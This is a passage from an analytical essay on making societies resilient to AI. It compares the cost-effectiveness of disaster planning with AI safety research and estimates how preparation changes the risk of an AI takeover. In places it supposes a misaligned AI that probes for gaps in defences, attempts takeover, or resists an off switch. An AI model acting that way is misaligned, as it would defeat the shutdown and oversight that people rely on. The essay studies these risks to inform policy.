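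His argument is most convincing for an AI that is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown, slow enough for people to notice, and still dependent on the public grid. It is a weak reply to people who think resilience is pointless against a superhuman AI, unless the physical controls are in place before such an AI exists.

### Little evidence and little money

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about whether resilience measures work against harms from AI. Many are at an early stage, and others have had no systematic evaluation. Research on other kinds of disaster suggests that preparation makes societies less vulnerable and helps them recover, which is some reason for optimism. But a misaligned AI, unlike a flood, might look for gaps in the defences against it, so success against floods is weaker evidence that preparation would work against AI.

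Neglecting one system can also hold back the others. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a government could protect its AI regulator's computers but leave the inspectors with no way to reach the office.

Since January 2025, companies and governments have begun to put money into resilience to AI:

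| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | Public understanding of AI, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 | Projects to protect the systems society depends on |

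The first figure is by far the largest, but it also covers other causes, so the amount for resilience could be much smaller. Bengio and colleagues consider known spending small compared with investment in AI, which included $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI in 2024. They also explain that markets provide too little resilience because everyone benefits from it, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Apart from the British grants, most of the smaller programmes concern jobs and education, which may be worthwhile but wouldn't help a city get through a month without electricity.

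AI could make societies more resilient. Bengio and colleagues mention better disaster forecasts, faster repair of insecure software, and support for governments whose staff are overwhelmed. This partly conflicts with Gruetzemacher's plan. If a country uses AI to run its ambulances and distribute its food, it may cope better with storms and epidemics, but shutting down the AI would kill more people. To cope with both disasters and an AI shutdown, the country would have to regularly practise running those services without AI, which costs money and would seem unnecessary in most years.

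### Comparing disaster planning with AI safety

In two papers, Denkenberger, Sandberg, Tieman and Pearce asked whether a donor would do more good by preparing for disasters or by funding AI safety research. In the 2021 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues propose spending about $30 million to prepare for a loss of electricity and industry. The money would pay for a network of shortwave radios, tested instructions for making basic tools and safe water, and government plans for moving people closer to food. The radio network would cost about $5 million and have 10 large transmitters and 4,000 receivers, placed so that 80% of the world's population could reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles.

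*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and sugar made from plant fibre. Storing enough ordinary food for five to ten years would be extremely expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

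Both papers use Monte Carlo models, which repeat a calculation thousands of times, with a random value for each uncertain input, to produce a range of results. Each paper has one version of its model based partly on a poll or survey, and another in which Sandberg chose the inputs. The table gives average inputs for the worst disaster in each paper, which is a global loss of industry in the first and a nuclear war between America and Russia in the second. The last two rows give the probability, according to the models, that disaster planning does more good per dollar than AI safety.

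| | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented by planning | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Years the planning stays useful | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Confidence for the next dollar | Over 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
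| Confidence for the last dollar of the programme | 88% | 50% | 84% | 93% |

The "next dollar" figures are so high largely because hardly anyone had worked on these plans. The models assume that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. They compare almost the first dollar spent on disaster planning with a dollar spent on AI safety after that field has received $3 billion.

Multiplying the averages from the food survey shows where the benefit comes from:

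$$0.006 \times 20 \times 0.42 \times 0.30 \approx 1.5\%$$

So about $100 million of planning would save around 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential. For AI, the 2022 paper's inputs imply a risk of roughly 5% over a century. They also imply that doubling the work on AI safety would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, which saves only

$$0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.15\%$$

Doubling the safety work would mean adding 500 researchers at about $6 million each over their careers, or $3 billion in total. In the full model, which allows for the uncertainty in every input, food's advantage per dollar is about 20 to 1, smaller than in this simple arithmetic. The advantage would shrink to about 2 to 1 if doubling the safety work prevented 30% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%.

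These AI inputs are now badly out of date. The 2022 paper cites GPT-3 as a sign that AI was becoming more general, and puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. It also says that resilient foods would stop being useful once advanced AI either destroyed humanity or provided better technology. If that happens in three years instead of twenty, the 1.5% falls to about 0.2%. But the chance of war may have risen since 2022, which would make food planning more valuable in each year before then.

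The survey is another weakness. Denkenberger and colleagues sent it to 32 researchers and got eight replies, two from the paper's own authors. Four of the eight came from people affiliated with ALLFED, which ran the survey and works on resilient foods. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the results in favour of food. It also warns that uncertainty about the model and the far future should considerably reduce confidence in the headline figures.

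### What the models leave out

Neither paper calculates whether a disaster would make AI more dangerous. Both treat the disaster and the AI as independent, which the 2022 paper compares to studying two separate universes. That paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since a nuclear war could prevent anyone from ever developing advanced AI. The survey mentioned that a disaster might lead people to put worse values into AI, so some respondents may have allowed for this in their answers, but nobody can tell how much it contributed to the 42%.

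The models therefore compare two ways to spend money, and they can't show that food planning lowers the risk from AI. Including a link between the two could raise or lower the estimated value of disaster planning. Planning would be more valuable if making shutdowns survivable helps people stop a rogue AI, and somewhat less valuable if the collapse it prevents would have delayed AI until people knew how to make it safe.

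Three experts reviewed the 2022 paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* quotes their main points. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, was struck by the paper's potential importance but thought it would be "premature to reallocate funding" from AI safety because of this paper alone. He wanted evidence that spending $86 million would be better than doing nothing, since even without it companies would have a strong incentive to produce resilient foods once ordinary food became scarce.

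Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement, objected that the paper neither explained the choice of model structure nor tested other structures. The third reviewer, Janzwood, considered the model an important contribution but wanted more discussion of uncertainties that research could reduce, such as the foods' effects on health. In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that several of their assumptions could affect the findings, and said they expected nuclear war and advanced AI to interact in many ways.

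Bates's objection is good, but it applies better to a slow food crisis than to a sudden one. A company can't build a factory in the few months before stored food runs out, and after a loss of industry it might not be able to build one at all. Hanea's objection is harder to answer, because the assumption that disasters and AI are independent is part of the structure she wanted tested.

### A rough estimate

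Since no published model includes the effect of disasters on AI takeover, the best available substitute is a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI attempts a takeover. In 20% of attempts, strain decides the outcome, so the AI wins against a strained society and loses against a healthy one. The chance that society is strained at the time is 30%, and preparation reduces that chance by a quarter. The risk then falls by

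$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.0015$$

or 0.15 percentage points. If another 40% of attempts succeed whatever state society is in, the total risk falls from 4.6% to 4.45%. Preparation has removed about a thirtieth of it.

The result depends most on how often strain decides the outcome. If AI improves so fast that strain decides only 2% of attempts, the benefit falls to 0.015 points. If AI levels off just below the strength it needs to defeat a healthy society, strain might decide 60% of attempts, and the benefit would be 0.45 points.

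A reduction of 0.15 percentage points would still be worth a lot of money. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, the reduction would save 12 million lives on average. The 2021 paper estimates that protecting the world's power grids against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost around $100 billion. If that protection achieved the whole reduction, it would save a life for about $8,000, not counting lives saved in ordinary disasters. But it probably wouldn't, since wars and food shortages would still cause strain.

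The estimate also leaves out Gruetzemacher's effect. Suppose a timely shutdown would stop 10% of attempts, none of which preparation would stop in other ways, and preparation raises the chance that leaders order the shutdown from 30% to 50%. This would reduce the risk by another 0.2 percentage points (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20), more than the first effect. Preparation might also make governments less desperate, and so less likely to rush AI development, but it would be hard to justify even a hypothetical number for that.

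### How preparation could backfire

The benefit is small enough that a modest mistake could cancel it. In the example, the 0.15-point benefit would disappear if preparation raised the chance of a takeover attempt from 10% to about 10.3%.

Preparing for other disasters could divert effort from AI safety. Food scientists and AI researchers are mostly different people, so a bigger food programme wouldn't take many staff away from AI safety. Money and political attention are easier to divert. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is less contentious than slowing AI development, but that could also lead a government to choose it as a substitute. For example, a minister could present a new grain store as action on AI risk and avoid confronting AI companies.

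Preparation could also create a false sense of security. Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate this effect for nuclear war, where a backup food supply might make governments less afraid to build weapons. They looked at how much Cold War arsenals shrank after scientists warned of nuclear winter, and concluded that complacency would cancel only about 1% of the benefit, though their models use averages of 4% and 0.4%.

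Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI. Companies competing for customers probably don't consider the government's grain reserves, so food reserves seem unlikely to make them reckless. Shutdown controls are more worrying because a company could present an off switch as proof that its AI was safe to release, even if nobody had tested the switch against an AI that was trying to stop people from using it.

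The usual answer to unreliable protection is defence in depth, which means having several layers so that no single failure is disastrous. The 2022 paper describes three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding to it before it spreads, and being resilient enough to survive it. A disaster becomes existential only if it gets through all three. Because the first money spent on a neglected layer usually does the most good, the paper suggests that funding the three about equally is usually best. For AI, this is an argument for spending more on resilience, but not for taking the money from prevention.

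Strain can make the layers fail together. Suppose each of three layers fails 10% of the time in a normal year and 50% of the time in a crisis year, and one year in ten is a crisis. Each layer then fails 14% of the time on average. Someone who assumed that the failures were independent would expect all three to fail 0.14³ ≈ 0.27% of the time. The true figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.1^3 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 = 1.34\%$$

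which is about five times higher, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from crisis years. If preparation lowered each layer's failure rate in a crisis from 50% to 30%, the total would fall to 0.36%. Halving the failure rate in normal years would only bring it down to about 1.26%.

So the most valuable preparation against AI may be fairly narrow. The people who monitor AI systems, investigate cyberattacks and have the authority to order a shutdown need backup power, a way to communicate without the internet, and a guarantee that they won't be reassigned to another disaster, such as a flood. This would cost far less than feeding a country through a blackout, although these people will probably stop coming to work if their families have nothing to eat.
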